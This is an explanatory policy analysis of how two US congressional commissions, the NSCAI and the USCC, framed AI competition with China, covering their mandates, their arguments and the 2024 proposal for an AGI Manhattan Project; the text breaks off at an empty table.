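# How US national security commissions framed AI competition with China

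## What are the two commissions, and what power do they have?

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) are advisory bodies that the US Congress created to study national security. The NSCAI was a temporary commission with 15 members that worked from 2019 to 2021. Its final report, in March 2021, was about how America could win a competition in artificial intelligence (AI), above all against China. The USCC, which is permanent and has 12 members, reports to Congress every year on the economic and security relationship with China. In 2024 it called for a government program like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can.

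Both groups described AI as a race between two countries. Neither had the power to start a single one of the programs it recommended.

### What a congressional commission is

US law does not define a congressional commission. *Congressional Commissions* (2026), a guide from Congress's research staff at the Congressional Research Service, uses a working definition with five parts: Congress establishes the body, the body is temporary, its job is to advise or to organize a commemoration, members of Congress appoint some or all of its members, and it reports to Congress. By that definition, Congress created 174 commissions between 1989 and 2025, on subjects from the September 11 attacks to the centennial of Route 66. The 174 include the NSCAI but not the USCC, which has no end date. The USCC fits the other four parts of the definition and works in much the same way.

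Commissioners are usually outside experts, current or former officials, or members of the public. They hold hearings, do research, travel, and send Congress a report. Congress does not have to act on their recommendations or reply to them. Congress can give a commission more power, as it did five times with commissions on closing military bases. Once the President approved a commission's list of bases, the list took effect unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting all of it. Congress gave the NSCAI and the USCC no such power, so their recommendations become policy only if Congress legislates or the executive branch acts.

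Congress sets up such commissions because commissioners can give a complicated subject more time than legislators have, and because a report signed by commissioners from both parties is harder to dismiss as partisan. The Congressional Research Service also records critics' view that commissions let legislators take credit for addressing a hard question without taking a position on it, and blame the commission if the answer is unpopular.

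### The NSCAI, 2018 to 2021

Congress created the NSCAI in section 1051 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2019. The NDAA is the annual law that sets American defense policy. In the preface to the NSCAI's *Final Report* the commissioners described their task as recommending ways to advance AI and related technologies for the country's security and defense. Congress told them to look at competitiveness, ways to keep a technological advantage, international cooperation, research funding, the workforce, the risks of military use, ethics, data standards and the future evolution of AI. The commissioners' summary of those instructions names no country. (An "advantage" does have to be an advantage over somebody, so the instructions leaned toward comparison from the start.)

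Members of Congress appointed 12 of the 15 commissioners, and the executive branch chose the other three. Congress had placed the commission "in the executive branch", but Trump (2018), in *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, objected that a body with so many legislative appointees could not constitutionally be part of that branch. He said his administration would treat it as an independent entity.

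The commissioners began work in the spring of 2019 and delivered an initial report that July. "There's not a lot of substance in the report," the vice chair, Robert Work, told reporters, according to C4ISRNET (2019). Congress then extended the deadline for the final report to March 2021, which moved it away from the November 2020 election and meant a newly elected Congress would receive it. In the meantime, the commission published interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, two quarterly memorandums, and a series of papers on the COVID-19 pandemic, because the commissioners thought AI was moving too fast for them to save everything for the end. Congress enacted some of their recommendations before the final report appeared. ExecutiveGov's *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted* reported that the commission was due to dissolve on October 1, 2021.

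The commissioners wrote in their preface that they held five public plenary sessions, streamed about 15 hours of deliberation online and released more than 2,500 pages. They presented this openness as a principle, but the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, had also sued the commission, and a judge ordered it to announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds*. EPIC (2021) credited the lawsuit for the public's presence at the last meeting, where the commissioners voted to approve the final report. They reached consensus on it, although Eric Horvitz of Microsoft abstained from work on the recommendations about government relations with the private sector to avoid a conflict of interest.

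### The USCC, since 2000

The USCC grew out of concern about trade. In 2000 Congress was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization and whether to give Chinese goods normal tariff treatment permanently. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, said in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that Congress approved both steps but wanted someone to monitor China and the executive branch. Congress created the commission on October 30, 2000, also in a defense authorization law, and gave it the staff and leased offices of an earlier commission on the trade deficit.

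The USCC's *Charter* sets the membership rules. The Speaker of the House, the House minority leader, and the Senate majority and minority leaders each choose three commissioners, though another Senate officer formally appoints the Senate leaders' choices. Each party has one of these leaders in each chamber, so each party gets six seats regardless of election results. Terms last about two years, and members can serve again. Members must know about national security and US-China relations, but Congress did not require knowledge of AI when it wrote the requirements in 2000. Each member has one vote, and a majority of members makes a quorum.

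In practice the commissioners aim for unanimity. All 12 voted for the November 2025 report, which Price (2025) introduced in *Opening Statement of Chair Reva Price* as "once again, a unanimous report". Unanimity on a body with this make-up is real evidence that the parties agree, but much weaker evidence that a technical judgment is right, because the leaders who pick the members do not pick them for their technical judgment.

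The USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) reflects a typical year's work. The commissioners held six public hearings and heard 50 expert witnesses from government, business, universities and think tanks. They received briefings, some of them classified, from the military and the intelligence agencies, and visited four countries in Southeast Asia. They then agreed on 28 recommendations and marked ten as the most important. Six hearings is the usual number, according to Kuiken, and a Republican and a Democrat co-chair each one. The commissioners can put witnesses under oath and request information directly from the Pentagon, the Central Intelligence Agency and other departments, but their charter doesn't give them the power to force private witnesses to appear.

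Staffing and travel both affected how much the commissioners could find out about AI in China. In 2025 they had a staff of 19, whose policy analysts worked either on economics and trade or on security and foreign affairs, with no separate technology team. Their fact-finding trip to Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou in July 2026 was the first of its kind since 2019, according to Li (2026), in *US congressional group plans annual visits to China after trade trip*. The group had therefore made no such visit for about five years when it issued its 2024 proposal on AGI. Its members could still learn a good deal from witnesses, contractors and classified briefings, though that is not the same as talking to the people who build AI in Hangzhou.

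The bigger difference from the NSCAI is the question Congress asked. Congress set up the USCC to report on how trade and economic ties with China affect American national security, and wrote 11 topics into its charter. All of them concern China, including its weapons sales, armed forces, cyber operations, energy demand, censorship, and the safety of its food exports. AI is not one of the 11, but the USCC covers it under advanced technology or military plans, and has given it more space over time. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's bid to control the "AI stack", the layers of technology from chips up to finished models.

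A commission with that mandate will see AI as a China problem, since its job is to find China problems. Its members may still be right, but nobody asked them to weigh the danger from China against other dangers from AI, such as accidents or misuse at home, so their reports can't settle how the two compare. The NSCAI's members were asked about AI in general, so they were making their own judgment when they put China at the center of their answer.

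### How advice can turn into policy

The commissions' most direct route into law is the NDAA. Congress passes one every year, so commissioners always have a bill to which their proposals could be added. The NSCAI made this easier by supplying draft legislative text, along with draft executive orders, with its recommendations. The House Armed Services Committee (2020) list of amendments to one subcommittee's share of the fiscal 2021 bill includes two sets of the commission's proposals. Jim Langevin, a Democrat, submitted one, described as "NSCAI Recommendations for NDAA", and Elise Stefanik, a Republican, submitted the other. Both were in a single package of several dozen amendments, which also covered supercavitating ammunition and the digitization of paper records.

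After a recommendation enters a committee's draft, the House and Senate still have to agree on a final text. Defense Daily's *AI Commission Urges Congress To Retain Key Recommendations* describes the NSCAI pressing legislators to keep its provisions through that last stage. By the commission's own count, more than 19 of its recommendations made it into the law. That count gives a new office and a one-off briefing equal weight, so it measures activity more than effect.

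Hearings also help the commissions. On September 17, 2020, a House Armed Services subcommittee held one on the NSCAI's recommendations, according to Inside Defense. Legislators who write the defense bill questioned the people who wanted those recommendations included in it.

The commissions can get press coverage without anyone voting on their proposals. Their meetings and press releases can get far more attention than the same information from a congressional committee, the Congressional Research Service notes, and the prestige of well-known commissioners can make their proposals more credible. The coverage also reaches readers abroad. On the day the USCC published its 2026 report, Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) covered its 30 recommendations for Chinese-speaking readers. A phrase such as "Manhattan Project" spreads easily through press coverage, whether or not the proposal behind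 it is adopted.

The commissions also gain influence when commissioners and staff move to other government jobs and take their views with them. For example, according to the USCC's *Commission Members*, Jonathan Stivers sat on the commission in 2017 and 2018, then ran the Democratic staff of the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and later returned as a commissioner. This may well be the most important route over the long run, but it is also the hardest to trace, because an idea that someone brings to a new office usually can't be matched with its source the way a sentence copied into a law can.

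### Four claims that often travel together

Race framing means describing AI development as a contest between countries that one side will win and the other will lose. A decisive advantage is a lead so large and lasting that the rival can neither catch up nor resist. A first-mover advantage is a much weaker idea. It is a benefit that goes to whoever gets a technology first and that later arrivals cannot fully match. The USCC's members wrote in 2025 that China was in a position to gain first-mover advantage in many industries of the future. A country can have that advantage and still face strong competitors for decades.

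AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds humans across all cognitive tasks. The USCC's 2024 wording added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system as good as an ordinary competent adult at everything might meet the usual definition but would not meet the USCC's.

With those terms in hand, the talk of an AI race with China comes apart into four claims:

- China is America's main rival in AI. Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, the opening of the NSCAI's final report, called China "an AI peer in many areas".
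- The contest can be won. In the same letter they wrote that "we must win the AI competition", which makes sense only if there is something to win.
- Winning would be lasting and decisive. An invented but familiar example: a senator tells an audience that whichever country gets there first will rule the century.
- The prize is AGI, and government should race to acquire it. This is the USCC's 2024 proposal.

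A person can accept that China is the main rival and reject everything else on the list. For example, an official might think that only China comes close to the United States in AI, and support export controls (rules that require a government license to sell listed goods abroad) on advanced chips for that reason. The same official might think AI is like electricity, which countries adopted at different speeds and for different uses, with no finish line. To this official, "winning" would have no clear meaning, and spending money on a crash program to win would make little sense.

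Others may think a country can win the contest, in the sense of having the best systems in a given year, but expect the loser to catch up soon afterwards. Eric Schmidt, the NSCAI's chair, held a similar view. Defense One reported that, at the meeting that approved the final report, he said America was ahead but China was catching up, and that it was "not at all obvious" to him that China would let America get significantly ahead. This is a reason to work hard to keep a narrow lead rather than a prediction of decisive victory.

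Someone could also believe in a decisive advantage and still oppose a government race to AGI. The advantage might come from cheap drones or from control of chip manufacturing. Or private companies might be on course to build AGI anyway, so a public program would add cost and danger without speeding things up much.

The claims also need different kinds of evidence. Comparing models, chips and researchers can show whether China is the main rival, but not whether a lead would last. That depends on how fast others copy or rediscover the leader's work, and Schmidt and Work themselves described AI as "often open-source, and diffusing rapidly". Justifying a government race to AGI also requires some reason to think that China is racing to build it too, and that getting there a little earlier, perhaps by only a year, would be worth the risks of hurrying.

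## How did the 2021 report argue that America must win?

The NSCAI argued that AI would bring power in almost every field to whoever used it well. It said that China was close behind the United States and intended to lead within a decade. Because time to respond was running short, it argued, the whole country had to mobilize, with direction from the White House and a great deal of federal money. The commissioners offered most of their evidence for the claim that China was the main rival, and much less for the idea that one side could win in any final sense. They did not propose a race to AGI.

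### AI as a source of power

In the report's executive summary, the NSCAI commissioners started from the belief that computers' growing ability to do work that once required human intelligence is "world altering". They reasoned that a machine that perceives, evaluates and acts faster and more accurately than a person gives its owner an edge in any field. AI would therefore give enormous power to the companies and countries that used it.

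The evidence in NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) was mostly a survey of what AI could already do. The report cited smartphones, pandemic forecasting and drug discovery, as well as Azerbaijan's use of Turkish drones and Israeli loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target, then crash into it) against Armenia in October 2020. But it admitted that "trying to employ AI is a slog even after the science is settled", and that many of the most important effects would come from algorithms that already existed, some more than ten years old.

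That admission matters to the argument because, if the gains come from patient adoption, a country can invent something first and still gain less from it than a slower inventor with better-run hospitals and armies. Two countries can also gain at the same time. So this step gives good reasons to want a lot of AI and to fear an enemy who uses it in war, but it doesn't by itself show that AI is a contest with a winner.

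### China as a peer

Schmidt and Work's opening letter called China a peer "in many areas" and already "an AI leader in some applications". The commissioners were more measured in *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, NSCAI's summary of their ninth chapter. They wrote that the leading indexes of AI progress generally put the United States ahead, but that the gap was closing quickly and China stood "a reasonable chance" of overtaking America as the leading center of AI innovation in the coming decade. They gave no figure there for how fast the gap was closing, but they listed Chinese companies' advances in facial recognition and language processing, the 5G networks that Chinese telecom firms were building abroad, large investments in startups, and a stream of respected research papers.

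Some of the sourcing was thin. In the January draft, the NSCAI commissioners supported the statement that China was already a peer in some areas with a footnote to one article, *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* Its authors were Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, and Eric Schmidt, the commission's own chair. For the statement that China could become the world's "AI superpower" within a decade, they cited a country ranking by Tortoise Media, a news company. Another footnote, about foreign students, has figures for 2018 that, read literally, would mean 98 percent of them had turned down American universities. (The percentages presumably measure something else.)

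The commissioners wrote that only the United States and China had the money, companies, talent and research base to lead the world in AI, and the rest of their evidence supports that well enough. But in calling China a "peer", the report relied partly on its own chair's assessment, which it cited as a source.

In the argument, China's strength is a danger only because its government's values differ from America's. After listing Chinese achievements, the NSCAI commissioners wrote that "none of this would concern us from a national security perspective" if the country were not led by a single-party authoritarian regime that threatened American interests. Schmidt and Work called China's use of AI at home "a chilling precedent" for anyone who cherishes liberty. In the draft, the commissioners pointed to the surveillance of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, though they also noted that over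 half of the world's advanced democracies used AI surveillance systems. The difference in values explains why an American would want America to stay ahead, but it is not evidence about which country will.

### A shrinking window

To explain the urgency, Schmidt and Work quoted Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, who said that leaders face a dilemma because they have the most freedom to act when they know the least, and have often lost that freedom by the time they know enough. They wrote that America's "room for maneuver is shrinking", so its leaders had to make big decisions now, even though much remained to be learned about AI. In the executive summary, the NSCAI commissioners added that American technological predominance was under threat for the first time since World War II, and that the armed forces could lose their technical edge within a decade.

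Kissinger's point is sound, but it applies equally to correct and mistaken warnings. The argument depends on evidence that the window really was closing, and here the commissioners relied mainly on China's stated plans and on the assumption that trends would continue. They stated that assumption, writing that China would pass the United States "if current trends do not change". Some of them went further in public. FedScoop, a trade publication about government technology, reported that leaders of the commission, including Schmidt, had said China was only a few years from doing so.

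Schmidt and Work wrote in the letter that a single plant made the vast majority of cutting-edge chips, and that just 110 miles of water separated it from "our principal strategic competitor". They were referring to Taiwan but didn't name it there. They said they didn't want to overstate how precarious this was, but noted that a recent chip shortage had cost one American car company an estimated $2.5 billion and warned that a "strategic blockage" would cost far more.

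The decline in US chip fabrication is probably the report's best-supported reason for urgency. The NSCAI draft cited a Defense Department estimate that the United States would have only 8 percent of the world's chip fabrication by 2022, down from 40 percent in the 1990s. This is a supply problem, though, and would need fixing even if China had no AI industry.

Schmidt and Work also used American history to make the response look familiar and affordable. In 1956, they pointed out, Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican wary of spending, and a Democratic Congress put $10 billion into the interstate highways, or $96 billion in 2021 money. "Surely we can make a similar investment in the nation's future", they wrote. They compared the White House council they wanted with the National Security Council, which the government created for the postwar world. Both comparisons are fair evidence that Washington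 can do large things across party lines. But a highway is useful whether or not another country builds one too, so the interstates are a better argument for investing in AI than for racing China.

### What the commissioners asked for

Schmidt and Work in their letter, and the NSCAI commissioners in the executive summary, put a number, a date or a name on their main requests:

- $40 billion to expand federal AI research and open it to more people
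- perhaps $35 billion in federal investment and incentives to revive chip manufacturing in the United States
- a lead of at least two generations over China in state-of-the-art chips
- a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, with the Vice President in the chair
- a Defense Department and intelligence agencies that are "AI-ready" by 2025

Schmidt and Work did not say what period the $40 billion in their letter covered. In the executive summary, the commissioners asked the government to double non-defense AI research funding every year until it reached $32 billion a year in 2026, which implies about $2 billion in 2022 and $62 billion over the five years. A commentary in Defense One (2021) gives a separate figure of at least $8 billion a year for the Defense Department, and notes that the commissioners were now asking for more research money than in their interim reports. Since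 32 and 8 make 40, the letter's figure is probably the yearly total for 2026, which is a far bigger request than $40 billion spent once. Schmidt and Work called it "a modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending in the coming years.

The chip target is the only item on the list that defines success as a lead over China. A chip generation is a step in manufacturing that fits more circuitry into the same space. New generations have tended to arrive every two or three years, so a two-generation lead is very roughly five years. The commissioners wanted subsidies to bring factories to America and export controls on chipmaking equipment, coordinated with allies, to slow China down.

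Being "AI-ready" was a different sort of goal because it did not depend on whether the US military was ahead of China's. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* described a military whose members have basic digital literacy and access to the infrastructure and software they need. The commissioners also wanted the Pentagon to get rid of weapons poorly suited to fighting with AI and spend the money on new ones.

Several White House bodies already dealt with security, economics or science, but the NSCAI commissioners argued that none of them could settle conflicts between all three. The new council was meant to do that while leaving those bodies in place. It would also write a National Technology Strategy, and a new assistant to the President would run the council from day to day. The commissioners wrote in the draft that leaving AI entirely to companies and universities was "not a winning strategy", but they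 insisted that they were not asking for a state-directed economy or a five-year plan.

Schmidt and Work thought the shortage of skilled staff was the biggest obstacle to using AI in national security, a bigger one than money or hardware. They proposed a Digital Service Academy to train civilian technologists and a civilian reserve of part-time ones. The commissioners also wanted easier visas and green cards for highly skilled immigrants, along with stricter visa vetting to limit "problematic research collaborations". These two aims are in tension because, by the commissioners' own account, much of the talent flowing into American research came from China.

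### What "winning" meant

The commissioners used the word "win" throughout the report but seldom said what would count as a win. Their clearest statement is the goal they set for the National Technology Strategy, which was to ensure "long-term, overall U.S. leadership in technology". On that reading, winning means being ahead and staying ahead, so the contest has no end, although the aim is a reasonable one for a government.

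The commissioners seem to have known this. "The race for AI supremacy is not like the space race to the moon", the NSCAI wrote on the first page of the executive summary, rejecting the comparison but keeping the word "race". In the draft they had explained that the Soviets and Americans ran separate research programs with almost no trade between them, whereas American and Chinese researchers shared projects, students, supply chains and markets.

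The NSCAI commissioners came closest to arguing for a lasting victory in a passage of the draft about online platforms. They reasoned that a service with more users collects more data, which improves its algorithms. Better algorithms give better results, which attract more users, until a few companies become entrenched. If those companies were Chinese, Beijing could harvest data from people worldwide and gain leverage over countries that depended on the platforms. The commissioners argued that whoever won the AI competition would be placed "to win a much larger game".

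This is a plausible account of search engines or social media, but it doesn't apply as easily to weapons, intelligence work or scientific research, where no crowd of users feeds the system. In the same draft, the commissioners also gave reasons to doubt that leads would last. They wrote that AI tools were spreading quickly, that many were open to anyone, and that as the technology spread, the main difference between states would be less its quality than "the way it is used". Both views can be true if a few countries stay at the expensive frontier while everybody else follows close behind, but that would give the leaders an advantage well short of a decisive one.

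### Ties with China and the danger of war

The commissioners named two prerequisites for winning: organization under the White House and "establishing the principles for continued cooperation with competitors". They thought cutting research and business ties with China would do Americans considerable harm, because those ties were often useful to both sides and helped the field advance. Instead, the NSCAI proposed "targeted disentanglement" in sectors that mattered for security, and a regular high-level dialogue with China on science and technology. The two governments would use the dialogue to look for joint work on problems such as climate change and to raise complaints.

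On military AI, the commission was both more hawkish and more worried. The fourth chapter of its report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, describes how armies with AI could start or escalate a war by accident. Weapons might fail, misread a signal, or interact with an enemy's systems in untested ways, and faster fighting would leave less time to de-escalate. Pressure to keep up could also push states to field untested systems and to build weapons that react too quickly for people to supervise.

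That last worry is about racing itself, but the commissioners thought most of the danger came from Russia and China. They trusted the Pentagon's testing and legal reviews and thought the other two countries probably had nothing equivalent, though they conceded that those countries' procedures were secret, "if they exist at all". In the draft, they advised their own side to "be quick, but don't hurry", a line from the basketball coach John Wooden.

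The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. They argued that states had not agreed on a definition, that inspectors could not check compliance without reading the code inside other countries' weapons, and that promises from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones". But they wanted the United States to declare that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to declare the same, even though nobody could verify those promises either.

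Their reason was the prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does something risky because it fears the other will. A government has less reason to hand nuclear decisions to machines if it has some confidence that its rivals are not doing so. The same logic could also apply to the rest of the report, since faster American AI development gives China a reason to speed up. The commissioners could fairly answer that a country gives up little by keeping machines out of nuclear decisions, but would give up a great deal by holding back on AI in general.

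The NSCAI also recommended talks with China about how AI might make a crisis worse. The commissioners wrote that China had resisted a strategic security dialogue for nearly a decade, but that its experts had joined several unofficial meetings on the safety of military AI over the previous year. The commission wanted Washington to build on that interest, and even raised the possibility of sharing with Russia and China safeguards against the spread of autonomous weapons.

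### AGI

The NSCAI discussed AGI in only one passage of the January draft, in a background chapter on the technology. The commissioners wrote that some researchers used the term for the goal of taking AI beyond narrow areas of expertise. They said success would have enormous effects on the economy, society and security, but that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed". They advised only that the country "should not shy away from" working toward systems with more human-like abilities. In that passage they did not propose a program, deadline or budget, or mention China.

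In the final version of that chapter, NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the commissioners kept the passage's heading, "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence", and its opening remark that AI's skills so far were deep but narrow. They also kept a warning, which they could have applied to "decades away", that forecasting AI is difficult because five years earlier few people would have predicted systems that write almost like humans. The letter and the executive summary do not mention AGI, and none of the main requests depends on it.

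In 2024, the USCC argued that government should race to acquire AGI, a claim the 2021 report had not made.

### From the January draft to the final text

The final report has the same 16-chapter plan as the January draft and makes the same case, but its wording is stronger in a few places. In the last paragraph of the draft's introduction, the NSCAI commissioners wrote that "a competitor" was determined to surpass the United States. The matching paragraph of the executive summary names China as the competitor. In January the commissioners wrote that whoever turned AI developments into applications first would "have the advantage". In March they wrote that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages". The new wording suggests that a lead in AI helps to extend itself, but the commissioners put no new evidence beside it.

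The March report rejected the comparison with electricity more strongly than the January draft did. The draft called AI "a very different kind of general purpose technology", while the March report said it was "not even comparable" to one. Both then quoted Thomas Edison on electricity. The draft described China as a peer in "some areas", and Schmidt and Work wrote "many areas", although their letter was a separate text that only the two of them signed.

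Nearly all the edits lean toward naming a rival and making the contest sound more dramatic. But a few changed phrases do not show a change of mind, because executive summaries tend to be blunter than introductions.

### First reactions

The commissioners submitted the report on March 1, 2021, after a unanimous vote, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). VentureBeat reported that Schmidt summed it up for reporters as a call for "more money, more talent, stronger leadership". He and his colleagues said their next job was to win support for it from the people who could act on it.

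National security specialists in Washington were mostly easy to persuade. In a commentary posted on the day of release, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it expected the recommendations and their urgency to shape the government's AI strategy for years, above all in the Pentagon (CNAS 2021). The consulting firm Booz Allen welcomed the report, saying it "dramatically reframes the conversation" about AI, which the firm now considered a necessity instead of a luxury. Booz Allen is a defense contractor, so its enthusiasm is weak evidence that the argument was right.

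Other readers noticed the qualifications. Klein, in the *South China Morning Post*, gave equal weight to the call to compete head-on and the advice not to decouple completely. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* covered both the commission's rejection of a weapons ban and its warning about unintended conflict. In CNAS's *AI and the Role of Confidence Building Measures Transcript*, from an event the same week, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner named the spread of AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction, such as autonomous drones, as one of two broad kinds of risk from military competition in AI; winning a race would not obviously reduce that risk.

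The fullest early attack on the report was The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*. The magazine's critic said the report echoed the Cold War, starting with a claimed "gap" that put China in place of the Soviet Union and AI in place of bombers and missiles. Even the education proposal, a second National Defense Education Act, took its name from the law Congress passed after Sputnik. The critic predicted that research universities would become outposts of the Pentagon, that exchanges with China would shut down, and that money for medicine and the climate would go to weapons. The critic wrote that Congress should first ask whether AI would really decide future battles.

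Parts of this criticism go too far. The commissioners had rejected a general break with Chinese researchers, as the same article acknowledges later. The worry about discrimination is stronger, because the commissioners recommended stricter vetting of Chinese scholars, and the critic doubted that anyone could do this without treating them unfairly as a group. The question about future battles was also good. The commissioners had asserted that AI would "transform all aspects of military affairs", based largely on military plans and a few recent wars.

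The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, later quoted the report's phrase "AI-accelerated competition" as an example of rhetoric that stokes fear that America is already behind in a race. It argued that such rhetoric serves the biggest companies. The critic in The Nation had likewise described a drive to "overtake" China. Both misread the report, because the commissioners said that the United States was ahead but could lose its lead. But a reader who skipped to the letter, which said America was "not prepared to defend or compete", could easily have concluded that it was losing.

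## What did the 2024 call for an AGI Manhattan Project ask for, and on what grounds?

On November 19, 2024, the USCC asked Congress to create and fund a program to race to AGI and acquire it. The commissioners proposed long-term contracts for technology companies and the military's highest priority rating for AI supplies. They did not specify a budget, who would run the program, or how to keep such a system under control. The chapter behind the proposal contains plenty of evidence about AI in China, but most of it puts the United States ahead, and none of it is about AGI. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who brought the idea to his colleagues, later defended it largely as protection against a Chinese surprise.

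### "Racing to and acquiring"

The proposal is the first of the ten key recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* and is about 130 words long. The commissioners called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, defined AGI in one sentence, and listed two actions for Congress.

Racing to AGI and acquiring it are different aims. If an American company built AGI with its own money before anyone in China did, and sold access to the public, America would have won the race, but the government would have only what any other customer could buy. Acquiring AGI presumably requires more, such as the government having its own copy, controlling who else can use it, or owning it. The commissioners didn't choose between racing and acquiring. A few lines later they described the goal as "U.S. AGI leadership", which fits racing better. Kuiken leaned toward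 acquiring when he told Axios in February 2025 that he would rather have "the United States government with this capability".

The commissioners defined AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains and that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Because a system must meet both conditions, this definition describes what researchers usually call superintelligence.

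That would matter a good deal to an official writing a contract, who needs some way to tell whether the supplier has delivered. A model that outdid every living chemist and mathematician but negotiated slightly worse than a talented diplomat would fail the definition as written. No test could cover "every task" anyway. (The sentence may also have changed after release. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, and The Washington Times (2024) both quoted it as saying that AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, while the version on the commission's website has "surpass".)

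### Multiyear contracts

The first proposed action was to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority" and associated funding for leading AI, cloud and data center companies and others.

Congress provides much of the government's money one year at a time, and officials generally can't promise money that Congress hasn't provided. A multiyear contract partly gets around this by letting an agency commit to buying several years' worth of something, usually up to five. If Congress later stops funding the purchase, the agency owes the supplier a cancellation payment. The Pentagon buys some ships and aircraft this way because a shipyard is more willing to hire workers and order steel early if it can count on later orders.

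Data centers have a similar problem, since they cost billions of dollars and take years to build. An agency could sign a five-year contract with a company for computing time at a data center that doesn't exist yet. The company could then borrow against the contract and start building. If Congress lost interest in the third year, the government would have to pay to end the contract.

"Broad" is probably the important word, because Congress normally approves the Pentagon's large multiyear purchases program by program and expects a stable design and a realistic cost estimate for each. Nobody could offer either for AGI, so Congress would have to relax those conditions and let officials choose the companies, products and prices. Companies would get more certainty, and legislators would give up some of the control they have through annual budgets.

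It is less clear what public money would add. The USCC chapter behind the proposal, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, notes that OpenAI, Google and Meta were already building infrastructure with tens or even hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips. It doesn't identify anything those companies needed for AGI but couldn't afford.

Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, came closest to naming such an obstacle. He told Reuters that energy was a bottleneck in training large models and suggested faster permits for data centers (Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*). Energy is a plausible bottleneck, but the recommendation did not include faster permits, and a company with a government contract can still wait years for a grid connection.

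### The DX rating

The second action was for Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give a DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". DX is the higher of two priority ratings, above DO, that the government can attach to orders under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which is based on the Defense Production Act of 1950. A supplier generally has to accept a rated order, deliver it before unrated orders if they conflict, and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. The Pentagon reserves DX for a short list of programs.

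Suppose an American factory has three orders for large electrical transformers: one from a city's power company, a DO-rated one from a shipyard, and a DX-rated one from a data center. If the factory can't fill all three on time, the data center gets its transformer first, then the shipyard, then the power company.

A rating changes which orders a factory fills first. It doesn't pay for anything or make the factory produce more, so MeriTalk's description of it as giving AI programs "top funding and resources" is half wrong. The funding would have to come through the contracts. The rating also delays other customers' orders, and legislators could easily overlook those delays because they don't appear in any federal budget.

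"Items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" is a very wide category that could include chips, servers, cooling equipment, transformers and gas turbines. If all of them had DX ratings, AI orders would have the same priority as orders for the few weapons programs that already have the rating, and it would do little to settle conflicts between AI projects. If only some AI companies had rated orders, they could get Nvidia's chips before their American rivals, and the Pentagon would be helping to decide which company won.

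The rating might not do much for advanced chips, the most important item. As the USCC noted in the chapter, American companies such as Nvidia and AMD dominate the design of these chips, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes almost all of them. The American government can use this law to tell Nvidia whose order to fill first, but not to compel a factory in Taiwan to do anything. The rating would have more force over equipment made in the United States.

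### What the commissioners left out

The recommendation has no budget, lead agency or deadline. Congress would give contracting authority to "the executive branch" as a whole, and the only official assigned a task was the secretary of defense, who would issue the ratings. Tong noted on the day of release that the commissioners stressed partnerships with companies but gave no specific investment strategies.

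The commissioners were much more exact elsewhere in the same report, although an advisory body can reasonably leave details to legislators. To tighten export controls, they wanted a task force that would answer to the national security adviser, have its own budget and staff, and include people from five named departments. They wanted the Department of Health and Human Services to oversee Chinese involvement in American biotechnology, and the White House science office to write a supply chain plan for quantum technology.

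The recommendation gave no figure, so Congress couldn't compare the AGI program with other possible spending. The text could cover a billion dollars for computing time at government laboratories or a trillion for a national network of data centers. In 2021, the NSCAI had attached amounts and dates to its main requests.

The commissioners also proposed no safety measures for the program. They didn't ask for tests before anyone used the system, a plan in case people lost control of it, or protection against theft. They treated safety as a subject for diplomacy. A box in the chapter describes China's part in AI safety talks. It covers the British summit of November 2023, an agreement that month between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to hold talks on AI risks, a UN resolution in March 2024 and a closed meeting in Geneva that May. The commissioners called China's engagement "surface-level".

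The proposal included no protection against theft, which is odd even if the only goal is to beat China. In the chapter, the commissioners wrote that China's models relied heavily on American technology. They described Chinese companies renting restricted Nvidia chips through cloud providers and building models on top of American ones that anyone could download. Given that reliance, an American AGI program without strong security might also shorten China's path to AGI.

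### What the chapter said about China

The chapter's list of recommendations mentions AGI, but the discussion of AI that follows, on pages 180 to 206, doesn't use the term. The journalist Garrison Lovely went through all 793 pages of the report for *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an article in Obsolete, and found only a handful of mentions, all in the sections that recommend the race. The report therefore gave no estimate of when AGI might arrive, no account of how China might build it, and no argument about what a country could do with it.

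One of the chapter's key findings is that the United States and China are "neck-and-neck". Someone reading quickly might take this to be about AI, especially with the AGI proposal on the next page, but the commissioners were writing about emerging technologies as a group, with one country or the other ahead depending on the technology. China had a clear lead in advanced batteries, for example. In AI, they described China's record as "mixed success" and gave these comparisons:

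| Part of AI | Position the commissioners reported in 2024 |
|---|---|
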